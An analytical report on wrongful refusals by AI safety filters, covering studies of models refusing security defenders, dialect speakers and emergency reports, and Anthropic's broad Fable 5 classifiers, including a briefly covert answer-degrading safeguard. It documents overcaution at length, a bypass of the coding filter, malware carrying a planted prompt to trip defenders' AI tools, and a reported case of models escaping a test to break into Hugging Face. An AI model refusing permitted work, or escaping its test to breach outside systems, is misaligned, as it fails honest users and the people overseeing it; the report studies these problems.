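|---|---|
| Contains security terms such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Contains no such terms | 11.2% |
| States that the user has authorisation | 21.8% |
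| Doesn't mention authorisation | 11.6% |
| Contains security terms and states authorisation | 50.0% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused system hardening requests at the highest rate, which is odd because hardening means closing off weaknesses before an attacker can use them. Such requests can't have been common, since the overall refusal rate was much lower.

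Surprisingly, the models also refused more often when students mentioned authorisation, by saying that they were on the defending team or taking part in the competition. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such a statement may mark the request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned to associate it with attackers, who often make these claims falsely. A simpler explanation is that students were more likely to explain themselves when their request sounded dangerous. The students chose their own wording, so most of the comparisons in the table are between different requests and can't rule this out.

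The team also ran a more direct test, rewording refused requests to remove the statement of authorisation. The refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that the statement itself caused some of the refusals. Some of the fall could be chance, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it on a second try.

The 50% figure is much less reliable. The published percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained the security terms and that about ten of those also stated authorisation, so the 50% would represent about five refusals.

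By the same arithmetic, around 255 of the 291 refused requests contained none of the listed security terms. Those terms may make a refusal more likely, but they can't be the main reason for refusals. The team also trained statistical models to predict which requests the language models had refused. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on a numerical summary of the whole text scored 0.83, compared with 0.57 for predictions based only on the presence of security terms and statements of authorisation. The language models therefore seem to refuse requests that resemble attacks overall, which would make it hard for a defender to avoid a refusal by swapping a word.

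All three language models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The team used pattern matching to find refusals and included vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional, so some of the 291 may have given the student useful help. The study shows that the models often refused defenders, but it can't show whether they refused defenders more often than attackers because it includes no requests from real attackers.

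### Do newer models still refuse defenders?

In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) asked eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find and exploit weaknesses in websites. Some targets were harmless practice servers that appeared under a real website's address. Five of the eight models refused at least 85% of these tasks.

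The models also refused too rarely in more realistic tests, which were built around real government, healthcare, power and transport websites. Jones and colleagues thought a model should always refuse these tasks, but six of the eight models refused 5% of them or fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task on the practice servers and none in the realistic tests. A model examined the target before refusing, as the team wanted, in only 18 of 800 runs.

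Few security testers put a practice server under a real website's address, so testers would not normally encounter refusal rates of 85%. But the results show that a model that judges the target by superficial signs can wrongly refuse many requests without being safer.

A well-known case from July 2026 involved more ordinary defensive work. OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The logs contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the staff had tried Claude Opus and Fable. They then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own servers.

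It is unclear how much harm the refusals did. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026), an opinion piece from a security company, says that the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face says that using AI let it finish in hours what would usually take days, and that running the model itself kept sensitive data in-house. But Cisco Talos points out that most organisations lack the expertise to change models during an attack.

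In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped it from finishing the job. The Ukrainian news report *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (InternetUA, 2026) describes complaints from security professionals whose identity a company had already verified. The same request might get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

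Attackers can also exploit these refusals. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, describes malicious code containing a fake request about nuclear weapons, apparently meant to trigger the safety filters of AI tools that defenders use to analyse it.

These accounts show that models were still wrongly refusing defenders in 2026, but people are more likely to write about a refusal than about a request that went through. Cisco Talos advises organisations to track how often models refuse their staff. That would give a real rate, but Talos doesn't publish one.

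### Dialects

Some filters treat the same harmless request very differently depending on the dialect it is written in. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters for image generators by having GPT-5.4 rewrite prompts in several dialects of English and checking how often each filter flagged the harmless ones. The results below are for NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier from 2022.

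| Version of English | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% |
| Chicano | 43.8% |
| African American | 32.4% |
| Indian | 15.7% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% |

In one example, a filter scored a description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it at 0.07 for harmfulness in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. The filter's threshold was 0.5, so it would have blocked only the second version.

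The filter seems to react to features of the dialects themselves, not just to unfamiliar spelling. The team added random typing errors to the standard descriptions until a similarity measure showed about as much change as in each dialect version, and the errors didn't account for the gap. Training the classifier on equal amounts of each dialect removed it, which suggests that the original training data contained too little dialect.

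Indian English had almost no gap, and Jamaican English speakers would have had fewer false positives than speakers of standard English, so filters do not penalise every nonstandard dialect. The type of error also depended on the filter. For Jamaican and African American English, the problem with OpenAI's moderation service was false negatives. In standard English, it flagged only 0.2% of the harmless descriptions and caught 30% of the harmful ones, but it caught about 5 percentage points fewer harmful descriptions in Jamaican English and 3 points fewer in African American English.

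A program wrote the dialect versions, and real speakers might use fewer obvious markers. The team translated the descriptions back into standard English and found that their meaning had hardly changed, but this doesn't show that the dialect sounded natural. The audit covers filters for picture generators, so it can't show how often a current chatbot refuses people who write in dialect.

### Short messages in an emergency

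How much people write may also affect whether they get help. *SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) simulated an emergency centre in which AI agents could send responders and issue public alerts. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to take the necessary action in 18% of urgent scenarios based on transcripts of emergency calls, and in 83% of those based on short written reports from disasters.

The study had only 40 urgent scenarios, and the percentages fit 5 failures in 28 calls and 10 failures in 12 reports. The difference is probably too large to be chance, but length may not be the cause. A caller usually asks for help directly, while a short report may leave out where the emergency is or whether it is still going on. The study also counted any failure to act as "over-refusal", so the agent may not have explicitly refused anything.

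The same study tested operator instructions meant to make the agents more cautious. One set told them to pass the case to a person when in doubt instead of acting. The failure rate in urgent scenarios rose from 37.5% to 65% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 44% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 62.5% to 100% for GPT-5. The success rate of attacks fell by at most 3.7 percentage points, because attacks rarely succeeded even without these instructions.

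This is a direct example of caution harming honest users far more than adversaries, but the numbers for the two larger models come from only eight or nine urgent scenarios each. The study also seems to count passing an urgent case to a person as a failure, which makes caution look worse than it would be in a centre where someone takes over the case immediately.

### Languages other than English

Explicit refusals of medical questions are now very rare in every language that *HealMed* (2026) tested. The study put open-ended medical questions to four models in nine languages and collected 3,600 answers from each. GPT-4o refused 2.0% of the questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, compared with none in English. If each language had the same number of questions, Zulu and Swahili account for 14 of GPT-4o's 16 refusals. GPT-5.4 refused about two questions in total, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

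A model can also fail to help without refusing. In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a set of safe and unsafe requests in ten African languages, and native speakers checked the content and translations. They found that models often failed to help with unsafe requests because of a poor command of the language rather than because they recognised the danger. A test that counted every useless answer as a refusal would make such a model look safe.

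A model's poor skills in a language would presumably spoil its answers to safe requests too. Speakers of these languages would then get less help than English speakers, and a looser filter wouldn't fix that. The separate safety classifiers were even less reliable than the language models at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Almost half scored 53% or less on a measure that combines both kinds of error, so we can't tell from it whether they mostly stopped safe requests or mostly let unsafe ones through.

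### What users say about themselves

The idea that models give worse service to less educated people comes largely from a 2024 study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes how the study added short biographies to multiple-choice questions and tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. The models answered less accurately and withheld information more often when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or an origin outside the United States. They were also more likely to sound condescending.

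Haq and Saldías ran a similar test on two newer models, asking each to complete 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics. In some versions the user stated their race or nationality and their job, and in others the user gave no biography but wrote the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singaporean English.

Of the two models, Qwen 3 never refused, while Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse users who said they were Black than users who said they were white. Refusals were close to zero when users wrote in a dialect but gave no biography, and Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect works as a kind of jailbreak.

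Their own figures suggest instead that most of the difference came from whether users gave a biography. Of the 1,743 responses they counted as refusals, only 38 were explicit. Nearly all the rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which is an understandable reaction to half a sentence. Users whose biography said they were Black got 630 of these evasions. Users without a biography got 116 when they wrote in African American English and 95 when they wrote in standard English.

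The gap between Black and white users who stated their race is still real and a bad result for Gemma 3. But it mostly shows that the model misunderstood some users more often than others, and it isn't good evidence that a safety filter was stopping them.

The best available check on education gives some evidence against the 2024 result. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models political questions along with biographies of imaginary users. The Llama models' refusal rates differed by 2 to 6 percentage points with the user's gender, age or education, compared with 8 to 17 points with the user's ideology or race. The models refused the same question more often when the biography suggested a conservative.

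The topic of the question could matter even more. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the questions about abortion but only 2.5% of those about Ukraine. A company might want its model to stay out of the abortion debate, so these refusals aren't clearly wrongful. Treating two users differently when they ask the same question is harder to defend. The study doesn't repeat the 2024 test, which used factual questions with correct answers, and it doesn't show how current models treat people who write in imperfect English.

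### Who is asking and who is being discussed

Some studies that seem to be about unfair refusals concern the people mentioned in a request, not the people making it. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 hateful requests with a blank for the target and filled each blank with 41 groups in turn. One was a request for an essay on why a group shouldn't hold important jobs at technology companies.

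The 2024 models refused most often when the targets were Mexican, Jewish or transgender, and least often when they were American, Canadian, French or Taoist. GPT-4o was a partial exception, because its refusal rates did not differ significantly between genders. The models should have refused all of these requests, so a lower refusal rate means more false negatives. They therefore protected French people less than Mexicans from this kind of abuse.

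The study did not test whether the models also wrongly refuse harmless questions more often when they are about Mexicans or come from Mexican users. The first is plausible, given how social media filters treat harmless posts about groups that are often targets of abuse. But a Mexican user may have no reason to mention being Mexican.

*VISTA* (2026) found a similar issue with photographs. Two open models often declined to answer questions about the person in a picture, and their refusal rates varied with that person's ethnicity. Qwen2-VL refused 51% of questions about Asian people and 35% of those about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of questions about Asian people and 49% of those about Middle Eastern people. Many of Qwen2-VL's refusals said that it shouldn't judge people by their appearance, which may be a reasonable answer to some of the questions. The other four models refused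 no more than 2.2% of the time for any group. Here too, the rates differ by who is in the picture, and the user could be anyone.

### Which groups bear more errors?

The evidence of wrongful refusals is strongest for people whose work requires them to handle dangerous material. Security defenders have documented such refusals in both older and current models, because their requests resemble attacks. Anthropic's filters have also wrongly blocked chemists and biologists, mostly experts rather than newcomers.

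Newcomers to these trades may still be refused more often than their experienced colleagues. An experienced defender can learn which explanations trigger refusals and leave them out, while a newcomer may assume that honesty helps. Campbell and colleagues' rewording test suggests that an honest explanation could make refusal more likely, at least with the models of 2024. But none of these studies compared novices with experts, so this difference remains a guess.

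At least one image filter produces more false positives for speakers of Chicano and African American English, and hate-speech classifiers have had similar problems with African American English. This evidence justifies testing every new filter on these dialects, but it doesn't show that every filter has the problem. The main evidence about people with less education and people who write in imperfect English comes from a study of models that are now more than two years old. Some models serve speakers of African languages worse, but mostly for reasons other than refusals.

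Researchers also mostly don't know how much of this unevenness adversaries have caused. Li and colleagues showed that training against attacks can produce new wrongful refusals, but they used exam questions and didn't compare groups of users. The studies that do compare groups mostly lack error rates from before and after a company tightened its filter.

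## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was launched with a deliberately broad filter?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 knowing that its filters would block many harmless requests. The company preferred this to delaying the model or releasing it with weaker protection. It has since explained the decision at length and published figures on how often the filters are triggered, but it has published much less about what the biology filter misses.

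Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but has different filters. Mythos 5 was at first available only to a small group of approved organisations. At launch, Fable 5's safety classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model). In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Programmers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback, according to the system card, the safety document published with the model (Anthropic, 2026).

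### Why Anthropic chose a broad filter

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. At the launch of Fable 5, it said this might no longer be enough, because well-resourced attackers could want help with high-risk research and models had become much better at real scientific work. Its example was a virus that gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. Without any special training for the task, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the virus's outer shell. Gene therapy researchers need this ability, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

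Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities they couldn't get anywhere else. The company judged that the unfiltered model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

The filter was also broad because attackers can disguise dangerous tasks as medical research. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, for example, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic said that waiting for a filter that could draw finer distinctions would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

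*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, defends the decision by arguing that the realistic alternative to being sent to Opus 5% of the time was being sent there 100% of the time. This is a good argument for launching, because a biologist who got Opus 4.8's answers on 9 June was no worse off than the day before, and everyone else gained a better model. But it doesn't settle how broad the filter had to be, since Anthropic could have launched with a somewhat narrower one and accepted more risk.

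### How the safety margin works

Anthropic's diagram of the biology filter arranges requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use requests, which could serve either purpose, in between. The classifier blocks everything on the harmful side of a boundary. Anthropic wanted to block harmful and dual-use requests, but it put the boundary further towards the harmless end than that required. The filter therefore also blocks requests in this extra region, called the safety margin, even though they are very likely harmless.

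The margin allows for the classifier's mistakes and also stops some jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 and dual-use requests start at 0.6, but the company blocks everything above 0.4. If an attacker disguises a request that scores 0.7 so that it scores 0.5, the request would pass a filter set at 0.6, but the company's filter still blocks it. A better disguise that lowered the score to 0.3 would get through. The margin also blocks harmless requests that score between 0.4 and 0.6.

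In a similar diagram for cybersecurity, Anthropic separates minor jailbreaks, which only get into the safety margin, from ones that reach harmful behaviour. It made Fable 5's cybersecurity margin much larger than in any earlier launch. But the diagrams have no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless requests fall into the margin or how many extra attacks it stops.

Anthropic also uses "false positive" in a narrower sense than many users would. It counts blocks in the safety margin as errors, but not blocks on dual-use research, because the classifier is supposed to stop that research. Blocking a vaccine researcher's legitimate dual-use request would count as a correct detection, so a false positive rate based on this definition would leave out some of the people the filter affects most.

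### What users and testers experienced

At launch, Anthropic said its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false positive rate. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US treated it as one, and said the filter had stopped legitimate security requests far more often than that in testing. The two rates are compatible, because most sessions have nothing to do with security, while a security team's sessions nearly always do.

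Independent testers found the same unevenness. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of tasks in a general set of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, mostly on science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks, it refused about 35%. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

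Vals AI also calculated Fable 5's scores in two ways, one with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused and the other with refusals counted as failures. The score on the firm's overall index barely differed, at 75.1% and 74.9% respectively. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 93% to 56% when refusals counted as failures, so the filter must have stopped more than a third of those questions.

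A small anonymous study, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how the filter treated much easier questions. It used 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and asked Fable 5 to reply with only the letter of the answer.

| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
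| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions under the same conditions, so the blocks almost certainly came from Fable 5's filters rather than a fault in the test.

The method is good enough to show that Fable 5 blocked a lot of ordinary coursework, but not to rank the subjects precisely. The study emphasizes that the filter blocked more high-school biology than virology, yet a gap that large between two groups of 15 would arise by chance about one time in ten. The overall block rate of 36% depends on which subjects the study included. The study also describes the biology blocks as misfires, although Anthropic had deliberately set the filter to block almost all biology. The results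 may not hold for later versions of the filter, since Anthropic can change a classifier at any time without changing the model.

### How a 5% average can hide a 100% block

Suppose 4% of sessions are about biology, and the filter interrupts all of them and 1% of the rest. It then interrupts about 5% of sessions overall (4% + 0.96%), and about four fifths of those are biology sessions. A biologist who has 20 sessions a month, all about biology, is interrupted 20 times, while someone who has 20 sessions on other subjects has about an 18% chance of being interrupted at all.

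These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's published average would be the same whether the filter interrupted everyone occasionally or a few people constantly. Counting by session also hides repeated interruptions, because a session counts once whether the filter interrupts it once or ten times.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, aimed at people developing the most advanced AI models. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would help other companies build powerful systems without adequate protections. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, which said the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful, for instance by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity.

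Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected the covert limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, mostly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and writes Interconnects, accepted that Anthropic had the right to use its visible filters, however frustrating they were. But he wrote that he could no longer trust the model in his field, and that the hidden safeguard looked like a way to protect Anthropic's lead over competitors. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that the policy would hold back people using AI to work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

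Anthropic apologised the next day, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and agreed to make the safeguard visible. By 11 June, the system card described it as a classifier that, like the others, sends requests to an Opus model. Lambert welcomed the change but said it didn't fully restore trust.

Users would report very few of an invisible filter's errors, however many it made. Someone whose harmless request got a weakened answer would probably blame the model or their own wording. They wouldn't know to complain about the filter, reword the request to avoid it, or try another model. The fallback figures wouldn't include these cases either, since Fable 5 didn't switch models in them. People whose requests were never filtered could also reasonably suspect the filter whenever they got a bad answer about AI training.

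In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved. Honest users bear these false positives, but they can now see the block and contest it by giving the fallback a thumbs-down, sending feedback from Claude Code or, if they use the API, filing an appeal form.

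Comparing the number of complaints before and after the change would be misleading. Complaints could rise because the filter had become stricter or because people could see it.

### How a bypass made the coding filter stricter

On 12 June, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning of the bypass Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier, which blocks the bypass but also flags more harmless coding.

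Anthropic said the bypass had not exposed anything very dangerous. It got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin and unlocked routine defensive work.

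Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the bypass look minor, but if its account is right, honest programmers got more false positives and very little added security. The episode is only a loose example of adversaries adapting faster than filters, because the people who got past the filter were researchers, and the pressure to respond came from a government as well as from the risk of attacks.

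*False Positives*, a July article on the German IT site it-daily.net, reports that developers writing low-level code in C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble. Words such as "unsafe" and "hook" could trigger a block or a fallback, although "unsafe" is a normal part of the Rust language. In one case, Fable 5 wouldn't look for unused lines of code without switching to Opus. These reports don't show how often this happened, and they don't separate the effect of the new classifier from that of the already broad launch filter.

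### What changed for biology in August

Anthropic updated the biology classifier in early August, about eight weeks after the launch. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, spelling out harmless uses in detail, and consulted experts inside and outside the company. It then made new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

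People asking about lab results, symptoms or biology coursework should now see far fewer fallbacks, and healthcare professionals can get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, though that model is now Opus 5 rather than Opus 4.8. Anthropic said Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

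The invented example can show what an 85% cut might look like if the remaining blocks all fell on one group.

| Type of session (invented figures) | Share of all sessions | Interrupted before | Interrupted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, toxicology and drug research | 0.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Other biology | 3.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Everything else | 96% | 1% | 1% |
| All sessions | 100% | about 5% | about 1.6% |

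The average falls by more than two thirds, but the virologist notices no difference. The real change was less clear-cut, but the benefits probably still went mainly to people with everyday questions, because Anthropic meant to keep blocking dual-use research.

The eight weeks also make Anthropic's estimate of the delay look reasonable. If Anthropic had waited for the better biology filter, other users would have lost access for those eight weeks, minus the 19 days or so when the model was offline anyway. The wait might have been longer, because without a launch Anthropic would have had no traffic from Fable 5 to learn from. It keeps that traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives.

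### Did misses fall too?

Anthropic says the retrained classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which is plausible given the more detailed rules. But simply raising the threshold could also have cut fallbacks by 85%, while missing more harmful requests.

Anthropic reported only that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. That could be true even if the share of dangerous requests it caught had fallen from 99% to 95%, which would mean five times as many were missed. The announcement doesn't give a catch rate for either version or any results from attacks on the new one. The August revision is therefore good evidence that false positives fell, but it doesn't show whether the filter now misses more dangerous requests.

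The figure also counts all fallbacks, including correct ones, so it only approximates the fall in false positives. If most of the old fallbacks were harmless questions, as seems likely, the approximation is close.

### Fable 5.1 and the cybersecurity filter

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with a *System Card* (2026) that describes how it blocks cybersecurity-related content. A probe reads the model's internal activity and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines what the probe flagged, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it.

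In Anthropic's tests, this system caught essentially all the harmful examples while blocking much less defensive coding than Fable 5's filter had. It resisted attacks about as well as that filter. One test used an automated attacker that could call the model 400 times, see when the filter blocked it, and go back to try something else. The outside testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

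This is better evidence than the biology announcement gave that false positives can fall without a matching rise in misses. But the filter caught everything in this test, so the result can't show how it does on harder cases. Part of the improvement also came from Anthropic changing what it wanted to block. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from.

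The new policy also affects the count of misses. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that one was permitted work and that in the other ten the testers had split an attack into requests that were each allowed. The policy may be right, since a filter that blocked every such request would also block a lot of ordinary work. But allowing more can make both kinds of error look smaller, because the company no longer counts the newly allowed requests as harmful.

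Despite these improvements, Anthropic chose a wider cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks. The company expected fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch but more than with Opus 5, a less capable model with looser filters. Anthropic can narrow the margin as its classifiers become more precise, but it has a reason to widen it again when its models become more capable.

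The safeguards also hurt performance outside cybersecurity. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, and that Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards. The two models are otherwise identical, so the comparison isolates the filters' effect unusually well. paddo also points out that successful attacks in Anthropic's own tests had hit the fallback model. If that older model is easier to attack, falling back to it can leave an honest user with less security as well as less capability.

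Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions. This is most likely the same improvement made in August, because the new model kept Fable 5's biology safeguards.

By autumn, some users also had to pay for blocked requests. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation or AI development classifiers block before the model produces any output. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, and says the categories it charges for had its lowest false positive rates as of September. A small charge might discourage someone sending thousands of test requests, but researchers also pay it when the filter blocks a legitimate request.

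The latest version, Fable 5.2, was released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and that organisations with beneficial uses can apply for Mythos through its verification programmes. The case for the biology filter has since grown stronger. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the new system card's account of an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on a project involving viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create new biological weapons.

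## What should change in refusal policies and jailbreak defences?

A company should block a request when the harm it expects to prevent outweighs the burden on the honest people it will stop. A block prevents nothing if the adversary gets the same help anyway, so evasion weakens the case for blocking. A broad filter is still easier to defend for biological weapons than for most cybersecurity. In both fields, companies could do more for the honest people they stop.

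### A simple rule for blocking

As an illustration, suppose a company blocks a request whenever

p(1 − e)H > (1 − p)C

Here p is the chance that the request is malicious, H is the harm it could lead to, C is the harm to an honest person who is wrongly blocked, and e is the chance that the adversary succeeds anyway by rewording the request or using another model.

As an invented example, let p be 1 in 100,000, H be 10 million and C be 10. If half of the adversaries would succeed anyway (e = 0.5), blocking prevents an expected harm of 50 and causes a loss of about 10, so it is worth it. If 95% would succeed anyway, blocking prevents an expected harm of only 5, so the company should answer. The harm prevented and the loss balance at e = 0.9.

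The better adversaries are at evasion, the surer a company has to be that a request is malicious before blocking it makes sense. A 1 in 500,000 chance of malice is enough when e is 0.5, but the chance must be at least 1 in 50,000 when e is 0.95. Under this rule, a company should block less as adversaries learn to get around its filter, but a company under pressure is more likely to block more.

Tightening a filter can still be right if it lowers e enough. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million conversations a day, the stricter filter stopped a little over a thousand more harmless conversations for each extra malicious one. It is justified only if stopping a malicious conversation prevents more than about a thousand times the harm that a wrongful block causes.

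### Where the rule needs care

Catastrophic harm can outweigh every other factor. If H is 10 billion, blocking is worth it until e passes 0.9999. But with e at 0.5, the same H would justify blocking any request with more than a 2 in a billion chance of malice, and nobody can estimate chances that small. H should also count only the harm that the particular answer makes possible, and most answers about biology don't make a pandemic more likely.

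Companies rarely know e. A company that thinks 0.5 and 0.95 are equally likely can use the average, 0.725, and blocking is still the better choice in the example. The bigger problem is that e changes. A universal jailbreak can raise it overnight, and it rises more slowly as open-weight models catch up. A block that made sense at launch may no longer make sense six months later, so companies should set a date for reviewing each broad filter instead of waiting for complaints.

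An average e can also mislead, because careless misusers and experts differ. Suppose 90 of every 100 malicious users are careless and succeed despite the filter 10% of the time, while the other 10 are experts who succeed 95% of the time. If each could do the same harm, blocking would prevent about 82 harms, nearly all of them by careless users. If a careless user could do only 1% as much harm as an expert, blocking would prevent the equivalent of about 1.3 expert harms and wouldn't be worth it. A filter that experts can beat therefore works well against harm that a careless person could do with one good answer, but poorly against harm that only experts can do.

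Several defences in series lower e, but each one adds less than the last. A filter that lets 70% of attacks through would, on its own, prevent an expected harm of 30 in the original example. Behind three similar filters whose failures are independent, it would prevent about 10, roughly the harm done by a wrongful block. If the same jailbreak beats all four, the last filter prevents no harm but still blocks honest people.

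The rule also gives ten thousand wrongful blocks the same weight whether they hit ten thousand people once each or a hundred people a hundred times each, although repeated blocks could end someone's research project. If the person wrongly blocked is defending a hospital's network, C should include the harm an attacker does while the defender is blocked.

### How broad should blocking be?

The best case for broad blocking starts from the fact that honest and malicious users can send identical requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to fix the flaws or exploit them. A filter based only on the text has to treat both people alike. The company can loosen a filter later, but it can't take back an answer, and an honest user who loses a day is harmed much less than the victims of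 an engineered disease. This argument is strongest during what AISI calls the adaptation buffer, the period before open-weight models catch up.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a conservative approach to dual-use work in biology and acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

Security professionals make the best case against strict refusal policies. Cisco Talos argues that attackers don't need jailbreaks because they can choose an open-weight model that rarely refuses, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Defenders who rely on the leading commercial models lose time to refusals that attackers avoid. Talos calls this the "safety penalty" and says it was worth accepting when commercial models were far ahead, but open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning. The engineer behind techtipsy complains more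 strongly that criminals don't have to ask anyone for approval.

These complaints come from people with a stake in the matter, and Talos gives no measurements of the gap. The argument is also in tension with itself, because if open-weight models are nearly as good, e is high, but C is low too, since defenders can also switch. The techtipsy engineer switched to GLM 5.3 on European servers and used it to confirm and fix the flaw.

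The argument still holds because switching models is harder for some defenders than for attackers. Talos suggests that organisations run their own model, rent one without the provider's filters, or build a gateway that sends refused requests to an unrestricted model. It also raises the possibility of a model shared across an industry. All of these take money, staff or both, so broad blocking in cybersecurity probably falls hardest on small organisations that lack the resources for a second model. Where an open-weight model can already do a task well, I expect a filter on a commercial model to hinder these organisations more than it hinders attackers.

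### Thresholds and partial help

A company can set a different threshold for each kind of harm, and the rule supports this because H varies so much. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes extra automated safeguards for models that the company rates "High" or "Critical" for cybersecurity on its own risk scale. This policy shifts errors from people who ask about recipes or contracts to people who work in the dangerous fields. There are fewer errors in total, but the remaining ones repeatedly affect the same small group, so that group needs another way to get access.

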